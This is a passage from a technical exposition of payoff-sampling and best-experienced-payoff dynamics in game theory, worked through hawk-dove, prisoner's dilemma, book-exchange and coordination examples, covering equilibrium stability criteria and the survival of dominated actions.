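| 1 | 1.67 | 0 | 2 | dove | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 or 2 | 1.33 or 0.67 | hawk | 37.5% |
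| 2 | 0 | any number | at least 0.67 | dove | 25% |

So 62.5 per cent choose hawk, compared with 75 per cent under action sampling. The difference comes from the buyers in the second row, who met easier opponents while playing dove and credit dove with the result.

With a single trial of each action, the two rules coincide in hawk-dove. A hawk earns more than any dove when it meets a dove and less than any dove when it meets a hawk, so only the hawk trial matters and w(p) = 1 − p. The rules differ in the standard coordination form of the same game, so payoff sampling must be applied to the original payoff table. In the coordination form, if u₁ is above 1, the buyer's first action wins when its trial meets a seller playing a₂, and it ties at zero when both trials miscoordinate. If ties go either way with equal probability, the buyer chooses the first action with probability p₂ + ½p₂(1−p₂),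 compared with p₂ in the original game.

### Equilibrium and dynamics

Osborne and Rubinstein define their equilibrium for players who may have different actions and payoffs. Let α be the distribution of actions in the first population and β the distribution in the second. Let w₁(a, β) be the probability that action a earns the highest total when an agent from the first population tries each of her actions k times against opponents drawn from β, with tied actions equally likely to be chosen. Define w₂(b, α) in the same way for the second population. The pair (α, β) is an S(k) equilibrium if

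w₁(a, β) = α(a) and w₂(b, α) = β(b)

for every action a of the first population and every action b of the second. At least one such pair always exists, by the same fixed-point theorem as for sampling equilibrium. For k = 1 only the order of a player's payoffs matters. For larger k the agent adds payoffs up, so their sizes matter too.

This definition is static. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, supplies the dynamic by letting newcomers choose by payoff sampling. This gives the equation used so far, now for each action separately:

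dα(a)/dt = w₁(a, β) − α(a) and dβ(b)/dt = w₂(b, α) − β(b).

Its stationary states are the S(k) equilibria.

A pure profile is an S(k) equilibrium exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein showed this, and *Strategy sets closed under payoff sampling* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2023) extends the result to sets of actions. If all opponents play the same action, every trial of a given action returns the same payoff, so newcomers always choose the best response when there is only one. If two actions tie for best, newcomers split between them and the population does not stay pure.

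### Giving books away

Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate the consequences with a game of voluntary exchange. Two people own two books each. Each values her own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3. Each decides how many of her books to give away, without any promise of a return. If she gives *a* books and receives *b*, she earns 3*b* + 2 − *a*.

| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
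|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Gives 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Gives 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Each book a player gives away lowers that player's payoff by 1, whatever the partner does. Giving nothing therefore always yields a higher payoff than either of the other two actions. This means it strictly dominates them, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give anything.

Now suppose that newcomers try each gift once. Receiving one more book is worth 3, while even the largest gift costs only 2, so the winning action is the one tried with the most generous partner. If several partners tie as most generous, the smallest gift tried with them wins. For example, a newcomer who gives two books to someone who gives her one earns 3. If she keeps her books when she meets someone who gives nothing, she earns 2 and concludes that giving is better. She could not have reached this conclusion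 if she had met the same partner both times, because dominance compares two payoffs against the same opponent, whereas her comparison also includes the difference between two opponents.

Write x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the shares of people who give zero, one and two books in a single population. The conditions for an S(1) equilibrium are

- x₀ = x₀³ + x₁(1−x₂)² + x₂,
- x₁ = x₀x₁(1−x₂) + x₂(1−x₂),
- x₂ = x₀²x₁ + x₂(1−x₂)².

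In the last line, giving two books wins if the player meets a one-book giver when trying it and people who give nothing when trying the other two actions. It also wins if the player meets a two-book giver when trying it but not when trying either of the others. The two solutions are no exchange, (1, 0, 0), and about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), where nearly half of the population plays a dominated action.

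At the second solution, people who keep their books earn about 4.05 on average, one-book givers 3.05 and two-book givers 2.05. The givers would earn more if they stopped giving, but the population averages 3.37, compared with 2 when nobody gives.

Sethi shows that only the equilibrium with gifts is stable. Close to no exchange, a small share ε of the population gives something. A newcomer usually meets three people who give nothing, and keeps her books. But she gives in two of her trials, and in each she has a chance of about ε of meeting a giver. About 2ε of newcomers therefore become givers, while only ε of those who leave are givers, so the share of givers grows at rate 2 − 1 = 1. The two kinds of giver gain newcomers equally fast, so any difference between their shares shrinks at rate 1. The linearised dynamic therefore has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the equilibrium without exchange is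 unstable because one of them is positive. At the equilibrium with gifts, (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), the eigenvalues are −0.84 and −0.95, so nearby populations return to it. Sethi's simulations suggest that every other starting state also leads there, including one in which 98 per cent of people give nothing.

These eigenvalues are for a single population. Sethi proves that an equilibrium that is unstable in one population remains unstable when the two roles have separate populations, but a stable equilibrium may not remain stable. In hawk-dove with k = 1, a single population converges to an even split of hawks and doves from every starting point, but with separate buyers and sellers the even split is one point on a line of stationary states. In the exchange game, the equilibrium with gifts remains stable with two populations. Linearising the two-population dynamic gives the same two eigenvalues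 for deviations that both populations share, and about −1.16 and −1.05 for differences between the populations.

### How much weight dominated actions can have

A dominated action can never be more common than the action that dominates it. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by swapping the opponents that the two actions meet in their trials. For every set of trials in which the dominated action wins, the swap gives an equally likely set in which the dominating action wins.

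Sandholm and colleagues say that one action overwhelms another if its worst payoff exceeds the other's best. If agents test all their actions, an overwhelmed action always loses the comparison and dies out. In the exchange game, keeping the books dominates giving both away but does not overwhelm it, because keeping them can earn as little as 2 and giving both away can earn as much as 6. An overwhelmed action can survive if agents don't test every action. Sandholm and colleagues construct a game in which agents test only two of three actions at a time and break ties evenly. An overwhelmed action keeps a share of about 5 per cent in this game, because some agents compare it only with a third action that occasionally does worse.

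Izquierdo and Izquierdo give a test for which sets of actions can be in use together at an S(k) equilibrium. Against opponents who also stay within the set, some action in it must guarantee more than any action outside it could earn. In the exchange game, the set of "give nothing" and "give one" fails because its best guarantee is 2, while someone who gives two books can earn 3. Every other set that leaves out an action also fails, except "give nothing" on its own. So for every k, at an S(k) equilibrium of the one-population game, either nobody gives or all three actions are in use.

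More trials make it harder for one lucky meeting to mislead an agent. An agent that gives one book in each of k trials loses k, and a single meeting with a one-book giver brings in 3. When k = 2, that meeting is enough to make giving look better than keeping, so the state with no exchange is still unstable. When k = 4, it is not enough. A single meeting with a two-book giver can still make giving one book look worthwhile, but an agent that gives two books every time loses 8 and gets back at most 6 from one meeting. In a population close to no exchange, the two-book givers therefore disappear, followed by the one-book givers. Sandholm and colleagues prove more generally that the state in which everyone plays a strictly dominant action is globally stable once the number of trials is large enough.

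The number of actions also matters. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, a strictly dominated action is never played in an S(1) equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that it can match or beat the dominating action only if the two trials meet different opponent actions, and then only in one of the two possible orders. If d is the share of players who use the dominated action, this happens with probability at most d(1−d). That is less than d unless d is zero, so too few newcomers adopt the dominated action to replace the players who leave. The argument also applies to asymmetric games in which both players have a strictly dominated action.

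It fails when only one of them does. Consider this game between a row population and a column population:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom, and (Top, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium. Let p be the share of row players who choose Bottom and q the share of column players who choose Left. With one trial of each action (k = 1), Bottom wins if it meets Left while Top meets Right, which has probability q(1−q). Left wins only if both of a column player's trials meet Top, which has probability (1−p)². The dynamic is therefore at rest when p = q(1−q) and q = (1−p)². Besides the Nash equilibrium, these equations have a solution at p ≈ 0.245 and q ≈ 0.570. Linearising the dynamic there gives eigenvalues of about −0.54 and −1.46, so this state is asymptotically stable, while the Nash equilibrium is not. About a quarter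 of row players choose the strictly dominated action in this state, because the column players' own mistakes keep both Left and Right in use, and Bottom can then look better than Top when the two are tried against different actions.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominated for both players, so it must disappear when k = 1. Cooperation wins only when a player meets a cooperator while trying it and a defector while trying defection. If c is the share of cooperators, this happens with probability c(1−c), so dc/dt = c(1−c) − c = −c².

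A second trial can change the outcome. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) studies a single population in which two cooperators who meet earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l, where g and l are positive and unrelated to the g and l of hawk-dove. If k is at least 2 and g and l are both below 1/(k−1), the gain from meeting one more cooperator in a sample exceeds the total payoff lost by cooperating. Cooperation then wins exactly when its k trials meet more cooperators than the k trials of defection do.

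When the share c of cooperators is small, the chance that the cooperative trials meet more cooperators than the defecting trials is about kc, since any of the k cooperative trials may meet one. Cooperation therefore spreads at rate k − 1. It cannot reach one half, because each set of trials is equally likely to meet more cooperators and sometimes they tie. Between zero and one half there is one stationary state, and the population converges to it from every interior starting point.

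| Trials of each action | Share of cooperators | g and l must both be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.2% | 1 |
| 3 | 33.2% | 1/2 |
| 10 | 41.0% | 1/9 |
| 100 | 47.2% | 1/99 |

With g = l = 1/2 and two trials of each action, cooperators in this state lose 0.08 on average, while defectors earn 0.42. Cooperation persists because a player who cooperates with one cooperator and one defector earns 0.5 in total, and if she then defects against two defectors and earns nothing, cooperation looks better to her.

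Each additional trial raises the share of cooperators only in games where the temptation to defect is small enough, as the last column of the table shows, and fewer games meet this condition as k grows. In any given prisoner's dilemma, universal defection becomes stable again once agents make enough trials. For two or three trials, Arigapudi and colleagues can drop the limit on g. The population settles at between 24 and 33 per cent cooperation if l is below 1/(k−1), and at universal defection if l is above it.

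Their range of 28 to 50 per cent applies to one population. If the two roles have separate populations with the same payoffs, the state in which each has the same share of cooperators as in the one-population case is still stationary, and it is also asymptotically stable. Near this state, slightly more cooperation in one population raises the share of newcomers who cooperate in the other, but by less than the original increase, so small deviations die out.

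### Choosing a reservation price

Payoff sampling can also discard Nash equilibria. In another example from Osborne and Rubinstein, a seller owns a good that is worth nothing to her and 4 to a buyer. The seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3, and at the same time the buyer names the highest price she will pay. They trade at the seller's price if it does not exceed the buyer's limit. The seller's payoff comes first:

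| | Buyer's limit 1 | Buyer's limit 2 | Buyer's limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller's price 1** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Seller's price 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Seller's price 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

All three profiles in which the price equals the limit are Nash equilibria. At (1, 1), for example, a seller who asks for more loses the sale, and a buyer cannot do better than pay 1. But only (3, 3) is an S(1) equilibrium.

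To see why, suppose that a share s₁ of sellers ask for 1 and a share b₁ of buyers have a limit of 1.

- A buyer's limit of 1 can win only if its trial meets a seller who asks for 1, because otherwise it earns nothing while a limit of 3 always produces a trade. Even then it ties if the trial of another limit also meets such a seller. If s₁ is positive, fewer than s₁ of new buyers therefore choose a limit of 1.
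- A seller's price of 1 always earns 1. It can win only if the trial of price 2 fails, which requires meeting a buyer whose limit is 1. So at most b₁ of new sellers choose a price of 1.

If s₁ were above zero in an equilibrium, b₁ would have to be both smaller than s₁ and at least as large as s₁, which is impossible. So no seller asks for 1, and no buyer has a limit of 1, since she would then never trade. The same argument eliminates 2, leaving only (3, 3).

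This outcome is poor for buyers, who get 1 of a surplus of 4. A buyer with a high limit pays no more when she meets a cheap seller, and she still trades when she meets an expensive one. Holding out for a low price therefore has no advantage to offset the lost trades when buyers compare actions. As fewer buyers hold out, sellers find that high prices work.

Osborne and Rubinstein's argument concerns stationary states, but the two bounds also show where Sethi's two-population dynamic leads. The sum s₁ + b₁ keeps falling towards zero, and then the shares at 2 do too, so the populations approach (3, 3) from every starting state. The last stage is slow because low limits lose to high ones only through ties. The share of sellers who ask for 2 eventually shrinks roughly like 4/t, where t is time.

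### Agents who do not see the game

One objection is that these agents ignore obvious facts. In the exchange game, a partner who gave two books would have given them whatever the newcomer did, so a newcomer who understands this will keep her own books. Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledge that their players attach a consequence to each action independently, instead of forming one conjecture about the opponent and comparing actions against it. For the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue, they concede that S(1) equilibrium makes sense only if both players "fail to understand the structure of the game".

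Ignoring structure also has the odd consequence that duplicating an action can make it more common. Suppose that each player has K copies of one action, which differ only in name, and one other action. A copy earns 4 against the other action and 1 against any copy, while the other action earns 2 against itself and 3 against a copy. Players choose the other action only if they don't meet it in any of their K trials of the copies, so its equilibrium share p satisfies p = (1−p)ᴷ. That share is 50 per cent with one copy, 38 per cent with two and about 25 per cent with five, because each added copy gives players another chance to meet the other action and earn 4.

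Osborne and Rubinstein reply that the rule is meant for players with poor information. The commuter knows little beyond which roads she can take. The standard approach would require her to form beliefs about the number of other drivers, their routes and how traffic affects her journey. Osborne and Rubinstein argue that trying the roads is more natural, and that it is her only sensible option if she does not know how her payoff depends on what others do. They accept that a better-informed player may also use the rule because she fails to see how her action and her opponent's combine, which they call bounded rationality. The experiments can also be virtual. Someone deciding whether to bargain toughly or softly may draw on past encounters that taught her to associate toughness with victory or defeat.

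The reply is convincing for the commuter but less so for the books. A person who gives one book and receives two can see both numbers, so she can work out by subtraction what keeping her book would have earned. The reply's strength depends on whether agents observe their opponents' actions or only their own payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on hawk-dove, where they say that payoff sampling suits agents who do not know the payoff table or get no feedback about opponents' actions.

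Rubinstein later answered the more general complaint that models of bounded rationality are arbitrary. He argues that every model needs strong assumptions, even one with fully rational players, and that a good model of bounded rationality should contain a procedure that makes sense and bears some relation to what people do. Trying things out clearly meets this standard. Keeping an action for good after a single trial is harder to defend, particularly for the two-book givers, who could learn from later encounters that their generosity does not benefit them.

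## When a strict Nash equilibrium loses its stability

A strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under monotone dynamics. Under both sampling rules it is still stationary, but it may not be asymptotically stable. If a few agents deviate from it, they appear in a few samples, and some of the agents who draw those samples then deviate too. The equilibrium is stable if these deviations die out and unstable if they multiply.

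### How rare actions multiply

In one equilibrium of the hawk-dove game, all buyers play hawk and all sellers play dove. After a disturbance, a small share e₁ of buyers play dove and a small share e₂ of sellers play hawk.

A revising buyer who samples k sellers sees at least one hawk with probability 1 − (1−e₂)ᵏ, which is about ke₂ when e₂ is small. With three observations and one hawk per hundred sellers, the exact probability is 2.97 per cent and the approximation is 3 per cent. The probability of seeing two or more hawks is only about 0.03 per cent. It shrinks roughly with the square of e₂, so only single sightings matter close to the equilibrium.

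One hawk among the sampled sellers makes up a large part of a small sample and a small part of a large one. It therefore turns the buyer into a dove only if k is below some bound, which depends on the payoffs. Let M₁ be the truncated mean of the buyers' sample sizes: the sum of k times the share of buyers with sample size k, counting only sample sizes up to the bound. Then about M₁e₂ of revising buyers become doves. In the same way, about M₂e₁ of revising sellers become hawks, where M₂ is the sellers' truncated mean, with a bound of its own. Close to the equilibrium, the dynamic is

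de₁/dt = M₁e₂ − e₁ and de₂/dt = M₂e₁ − e₂.

Its eigenvalues are −1 + √(M₁M₂) and −1 − √(M₁M₂). The equilibrium is therefore unstable if M₁M₂ is above 1 and asymptotically stable if it is below 1, as Arigapudi and colleagues show in their 2022 paper on hawk-dove games. At exactly 1, the linear approximation does not determine stability.

The two truncated means enter as a product because rare actions in each population lead to rare actions in the other. A share e₁ of dovish buyers leads a share M₂e₁ of revising sellers to choose hawk, and a share M₂e₁ of hawkish sellers would lead a share M₁M₂e₁ of revising buyers to choose dove. If M₁M₂ is above 1, this last share is larger than e₁, so the rare actions more than replace themselves, even if one of the two means is below 1.

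When the equilibrium is unstable, the populations cannot approach it from any side, because the negative eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which e₁ and e₂ have opposite signs, and shares cannot be negative. Arigapudi and colleagues prove the corresponding global result, that a pure equilibrium is asymptotically stable if even one path from another state converges to it.

### The bounds in hawk-dove

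Under action sampling, suppose a buyer sees one hawk and k−1 doves. Against this sample, hawk earns (k−1)(1+g) in total and dove earns k − l. Since ties go to dove, she becomes a dove if

k ≤ 1 + (1−l)/g.

A seller who sees one dove and k−1 hawks compares 1 + g from hawk with 1 + (k−1)(1−l) from dove. He becomes a hawk if

k < 1 + g/(1−l).

If we subtract 1 from each bound, the two remainders multiply to 1, so one bound is below 2 unless both equal 2. In the population with the lower bound, only agents with a single observation respond to a rare action. When both bounds equal 2, the tie-breaking rule leaves out sellers with two observations, so the conclusion is the same. If nobody relies on a single observation, the product is zero and both pure equilibria are stable.

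Payoff sampling changes the comparison. A buyer who meets the rare hawk while playing hawk earns (k−1)(1+g) in her hawk trials. Her dove trials were all against doves, so they earn k, and she becomes a dove if

k ≤ (1+g)/g.

A seller who meets the rare dove while playing hawk earns 1 + g in those trials and k(1−l) in his dove trials, which were all against hawks. He becomes a hawk if

k < (1+g)/(1−l).

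Both bounds are higher than under action sampling. Under action sampling, a rare hawk also lowers a buyer's estimate of dove's payoff by l, and a rare dove raises a seller's estimate of dove's payoff by the same amount, which partly offsets the rare opponent's effect on the comparison between hawk and dove. Under payoff sampling, a rare opponent affects only the estimate for the action the agent was trying when they met.

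| Bound on the sample size | g = l = 1/4 | g = l = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action sampling, hawkish population | 4 | 1.5 |
| Action sampling, dovish population | 1.33 | 3 |
| Payoff sampling, hawkish population | 5 | 2.5 |
| Payoff sampling, dovish population | 1.67 | 5 |

Higher bounds can only raise the truncated means, so for any mix of sample sizes, pure equilibria that are unstable under action sampling are also unstable under payoff sampling. The reverse does not hold. For example, suppose g = l = 2/3 and everyone has k = 2. Under action sampling, a single sighting never changes a hawkish buyer's choice, so the product is 0. Under payoff sampling, one sighting changes the choice in both populations, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4 and the rare actions grow at rate 1.

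More generally, if everyone tries each action k times, with k at least 2, payoff sampling destabilises the pure equilibria whenever k is below both bounds. If g equals l, this can happen only when k = 2 and g is above 1/3. The pure equilibria can be unstable with many more trials when hawks gain little from doves but doves lose a lot to hawks. With g = 0.1 and l = 0.95, the bounds are 11 and 22, so both pure equilibria are unstable even with ten trials of each action.

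### When a little more information destabilises

Arigapudi and colleagues give an example in which better-informed agents make the pure equilibria unstable. In the example, g = l = 1/4. In each population, three quarters of the agents sample the action of one opponent, and the remaining quarter sample the actions of two.

In the dovish population the bound is 4/3, so only agents with one observation respond to a rare action, and the truncated mean is 3/4. In the hawkish population the bound is 4, so everyone responds, and the truncated mean is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 5/4. The product of the two means is 15/16, so the pure equilibria are stable. If the better-informed quarter see three opponents instead of two, the mean in the hawkish population rises to 3/2 and the product rises to 9/8, which makes the pure equilibria unstable.

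| Sample size of the better-informed quarter | Mean, hawkish population | Mean, dovish population | Product | Growth rate of rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| 5 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.25 |

A third observation raises an agent's chance of seeing a rare hawk by half, and seeing one hawk is still enough to make her play dove. With five observations, one hawk is no longer enough. With a sample of four, one hawk in four equals the threshold exactly. If agents played hawk when tied, the equilibria would be stable again at four observations rather than five.

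Play moves away from the equilibrium slowly when the product is close to 1. The average agent revises once per unit of time, so at a growth rate of 0.06 the shares of agents using the rare actions take about eleven revisions per agent to double.

Agents with a single observation are essential here because they are the only ones in the dovish population who respond. Suppose that a share a of each population has one observation and everyone else has K, where K is no greater than the higher of the two bounds. The product is then a[a + K(1−a)], which is above 1 exactly when a lies between 1/(K−1) and 1. For K = 3, more than half of the agents must rely on a single observation, and for K = 2 no share is enough. When g and l are equal, a bound of 3 or more requires g to be at most 1/3 or above 2/3. Action sampling therefore destabilises both pure equilibria only in fairly lopsided games with many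 very poorly informed agents.

### Coordination games in general

The same calculation applies to every two-action game with two strict equilibria. In the standard form, the players earn u₁ and u₂ at (a₁, a₂), 1 each at (b₁, b₂), and 0 otherwise. When nearly everyone plays the first action, an agent of population i who sees one opponent deviate would earn 1 from bᵢ and (k−1)uᵢ from aᵢ, so she switches if k is below 1 + 1/uᵢ. When nearly everyone plays the second action, the corresponding bound is 1 + uᵢ. For hawk-dove, where u₁ = g/(1−l) and u₂ = (1−l)/g, these are the action-sampling bounds derived above.

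Name the actions so that u₁ is at least 1. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, Arigapudi and colleagues prove that both pure equilibria are unstable if

- the share of population 1 with k = 1, times the truncated mean of population 2 below 1 + 1/u₂, is above 1, and
- the share of population 2 with k = 1, times the truncated mean of population 1 below 1 + u₁, is above 1.

If either product is below 1 (now counting sample sizes equal to the bound), at least one pure equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

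These conditions require u₂ to be below 1, so the players prefer different equilibria in the standard form. If u₁ and u₂ are instead both above 1, both bounds at (a₁, a₂) are below 2, and the product is the share of single-observation agents in one population times their share in the other. This product cannot exceed 1, and it is below 1 if anyone has a larger sample. Action sampling can then destabilise (b₁, b₂) but not (a₁, a₂), which both players prefer. For example, if u₁ = u₂ = 1.2 and everyone samples two opponents, the product is 4 at (b₁, b₂) and 0 at (a₁, a₂).

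The conditions also require each population to include both agents with k = 1, because their share is a factor in one of the products, and agents with larger samples, because otherwise its truncated mean could not exceed 1. The required share of single-observation agents depends on how far u₁ and u₂ are from 1. Arigapudi and colleagues use an example with u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 1/5, which corresponds to a hawk-dove game with g = l = 5/6. If half of each population samples one opponent and half samples five, both products equal 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With these two sample sizes, any share of single-observation agents above a quarter would be enough.

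If the two populations differ in how much they observe, one pure equilibrium can lose its stability while the other keeps it, even in a symmetric game. Suppose g = l = 1/4, as before, and every buyer samples one seller while every seller samples three buyers. In the equilibrium with hawkish sellers, the sellers' truncated mean is 3 and the buyers' is 1, so their product is 3 and the equilibrium is unstable. In the equilibrium with hawkish buyers, a single dovish buyer in a sample of three does not change a seller's choice, so the product is 0 and the equilibrium is stable. There is no mixed stationary state, so the populations reach the equilibrium with hawkish buyers from every state except the other equilibrium. The buyers do better despite being less informed, because the sellers' larger samples make them more likely to notice a few hawkish buyers and back down.

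### Sethi's test for a single trial

When players have more than two actions, one player's rare action can raise the payoffs of several of the other player's alternatives at once. Sethi calls a strict equilibrium twice inferior if, whichever other action either player switches to, the opponent has at least two non-equilibrium actions that would give a higher payoff than the opponent gets in equilibrium. He proves that under payoff sampling with k = 1, every twice inferior strict equilibrium of a two-player game is unstable when each role has its own population.

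To see why, let a share e₂ of the second population deviate. When a revising agent of the first population tries the equilibrium action, she almost certainly meets an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, and earns the equilibrium payoff. But for each kind of deviating opponent there are two alternatives that would beat this payoff if their trial met that opponent. Adding up these chances, at least about 2e₂ of revising agents abandon the equilibrium action. By the same argument, at least about 2e₁ of revising agents in the second population abandon theirs. The total share of deviators, e₁ + e₂, therefore grows at a rate of at least about

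(2e₂ − e₁) + (2e₁ − e₂) = e₁ + e₂.

Sethi applies the test to a coordination game in which both players have these payoffs:

| Own action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| **2** | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| **3** | 1 | 4 | 8 |

All three profiles in which the players match are strict equilibria. When both play action 1, each earns 2. If the opponent switches to action 2, a player earns 7 from action 2 and 4 from action 3. If the opponent switches to action 3, the player earns 3 from action 2 and 8 from action 3. All four payoffs exceed 2, so this equilibrium is twice inferior and therefore unstable. The equilibrium without gifts in the voluntary exchange game is also twice inferior.

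The test is easy to apply, but it misses many cases. No equilibrium of a two-action game can be twice inferior, since each player has only one alternative. Yet such equilibria can be unstable even with a single trial, as in the game with the dominated action Bottom. At its equilibrium (Top, Left), a column player earns 2 from Left and would earn 1 from Right. Against Bottom, she would earn 0 from Left and 3 from Right. A column player who meets Bottom once, while trying either action, therefore chooses Right. When a small share e of row players choose Bottom, about 2e of revising column players switch to Right. A rare Right changes a row player's choice only if she meets it while trying Top, so a share e of column players choosing Right leads about e of revising row players to switch to Bottom. The product of these two factors is 2 × 1 = 2, which exceeds 1, so the equilibrium is unstable.

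### General criteria for payoff sampling

Sandholm and colleagues build a general theory on this distinction. A rare action is a supporter if meeting it makes some alternative look better than the equilibrium action, and a spoiler if meeting it makes the equilibrium action look worse than some alternative. Sethi's test counts only supporters.

Both effects have simple bounds. Let L be what an agent loses by playing the alternative instead of the equilibrium action while her opponent plays the equilibrium.

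- A rare action supports the alternative if k is below the amount by which meeting it once raises the alternative's payoff, divided by L.
- A rare action spoils the equilibrium action if k is below the amount by which meeting it once lowers that action's payoff, divided by L.

Only the second-best reply to the equilibrium can benefit from spoiling, because it earns the most when every trial except the spoiled one meets opponents who play the equilibrium. In hawk-dove, a rare dovish buyer supports hawk among sellers by raising hawk's payoff from 0 to 1 + g, and the loss L is 1 − l. A rare hawkish seller spoils hawk among buyers by lowering hawk's payoff from 1 + g to 0, and L is g. The quotients are the two payoff-sampling bounds derived earlier.

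Spoiling can destabilise an equilibrium even when no deviation ever earns more than the equilibrium. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, give an example with three actions. Action 1 earns 3 against itself, actions 2 and 3 earn 2 against action 1, and every other payoff is 0. Nearly everyone plays action 1, and revising agents try each action twice. An agent who meets one deviator while trying action 1, and none while trying the others, earns a total of 3 from action 1 and 4 from each of the others. She therefore gives up action 1, although it never earns less than the others against the same opponent. When a share e of opponents deviate, a share of about 2e of revising agents have this experience, so the deviations multiply.

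A complete criterion must account for which actions help which. Arigapudi and colleagues give one in their 2021 paper on the prisoner's dilemma, for games in which each player has a separate population and everyone tries each action k times, with k at least 2. A strict equilibrium is unstable if there is a group of non-equilibrium actions, drawn from the different populations, in which every action is helped by another action in the group, through support or spoiling. If no such group exists even when ties count as help, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

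With two players, agents meet only members of the other population, so an action can help only actions in that population. When a share e of one population plays a helpful action, at least about ke of the revising agents in the other population adopt the action it helps. In a group where every action gets help, these effects form a closed loop, and each step multiplies the shares of the rare actions by k or more. Without such a loop, some action gets no help and dies out. The actions that depended on it then die out too, until only the equilibrium is left.

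Mutual defection in an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma can be stable when cooperation in one population encourages cooperation in the other but not the reverse. The payoffs are as before, except that a cooperator who meets a defector loses l₁ in the first population and l₂ in the second. A rare cooperator in one population supports cooperation in the other if the other population's loss is below 1/(k−1). Defection is therefore unstable if both losses are below this value and stable if either is above it. With three trials, the threshold is 0.5. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.6, cooperation by the second population would encourage cooperation in the first, but cooperation by the first would not encourage it in the second, so cooperation disappears from both.

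The criterion does not cover k = 1 with two players, because each step of a loop may then multiply the shares of the rare actions by only 1. This happens in hawk-dove, where trying each action once produces a line of stationary states.

From k = 2 upwards, giving everyone more trials can make a strict equilibrium stable but not unstable, apart from special cases with ties. Neither the effect of meeting one rare opponent nor the loss L depends on k, so each kind of help disappears once k passes its bound and does not return. Arigapudi and colleagues conclude that, in symmetric games, every strict equilibrium has a threshold value of k from which it is stable. This is consistent with the example with 15/16 and 9/8, where only some agents received more observations and others still relied on one.

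### Checking the criterion

Taken literally, the criterion requires a check of every possible group of actions. Izquierdo and Izquierdo replace this with a procedure much like the iterated elimination of dominated strategies:

1. List all the non-equilibrium actions.
2. Delete any action that helps no action on the list, itself included.
3. Repeat with the shorter list until nothing more can go.

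If the list is empty at the end, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable for this k and every larger k. If some actions remain even when ties do not count as help, the equilibrium is unstable for this k and every smaller k down to 2. With eleven actions, the procedure checks at most ten lists instead of about a thousand groups.

They state it for symmetric games within one population, where an action can help itself, and note that it extends to asymmetric games. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 2, a strict symmetric equilibrium is stable in one population exactly when it is stable with a separate population for each role.

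Consider a coordination game in which players earn 4, 6 or 10 if they match on the first, second or third action, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that nearly everyone plays the first action and that agents try each action twice. The first action then usually earns a total of 8. An agent who meets one user of the second action while trying it earns only 6, so that action helps nothing and drops off the list. The third action earns 10 after one such meeting, so it helps itself and stays on the list, and the equilibrium on the first action is unstable. With three trials of each action, the first usually earns 12, which exceeds 10, so the third action also drops off and the equilibrium is stable.

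In games of this type, Izquierdo and Izquierdo find that an equilibrium is stable if the number of trials, k, is above the ratio of the highest matching payoff to the equilibrium's own payoff, and unstable if k is between 1 and that ratio. With two trials, every equilibrium whose payoff is less than half the highest is therefore unstable, whereas all of them would be stable under monotone dynamics. With three trials, only those with less than a third of the highest payoff are unstable.

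When there are more than two actions, a population can return to an unstable equilibrium after some disturbances. In the example with two trials, the population returns to the first action if players deviate only to the second, but it moves away if anyone plays the third. Sandholm and colleagues give a stricter condition under which all nearby paths lead away. For two players and at least two trials of every action, it is enough that each non-equilibrium action supports some alternative or spoils the equilibrium action.

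The results also cover agents who try only some of their actions. If a revising agent compares her current action with one other, chosen at random from the n − 1 alternatives, a rare action is tried much less often. Each kind of help then multiplies the action's share by only about k/(n−1) instead of k. With eleven actions, a single action that helps itself is sure to spread only if k is above 10 and one meeting in k trials still changes the comparison.

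## When populations settle in a mixed state that is not a Nash equilibrium

Under both sampling rules, every path in hawk-dove ends at a stationary state. So if both pure equilibria are unstable, the populations must settle at an interior state, where each contains both hawks and doves. An interior state can also be stable alongside the pure equilibria, and then the outcome depends on where the populations start. Such a state is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because only sampling errors keep the worse action in use. Whether it is stable depends on how strongly each population reacts to a small change in the other.

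### The slope test

Suppose that buyers and sellers have the same response function w, and let p\* be the hawk share at the symmetric stationary state, so that w(p\*) = p\*. A disturbance moves the hawk share to p\* + e₁ among buyers and p\* + e₂ among sellers. Write w′ for the slope of w at p\*. About p\* + w′e₂ of revising buyers now choose hawk, and about p\* + w′e₁ of revising sellers do, so

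de₁/dt = w′e₂ − e₁ and de₂/dt = w′e₁ − e₂.

Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

- d(e₁+e₂)/dt = (−1 + w′)(e₁+e₂),
- d(e₁−e₂)/dt = (−1 − w′)(e₁−e₂).

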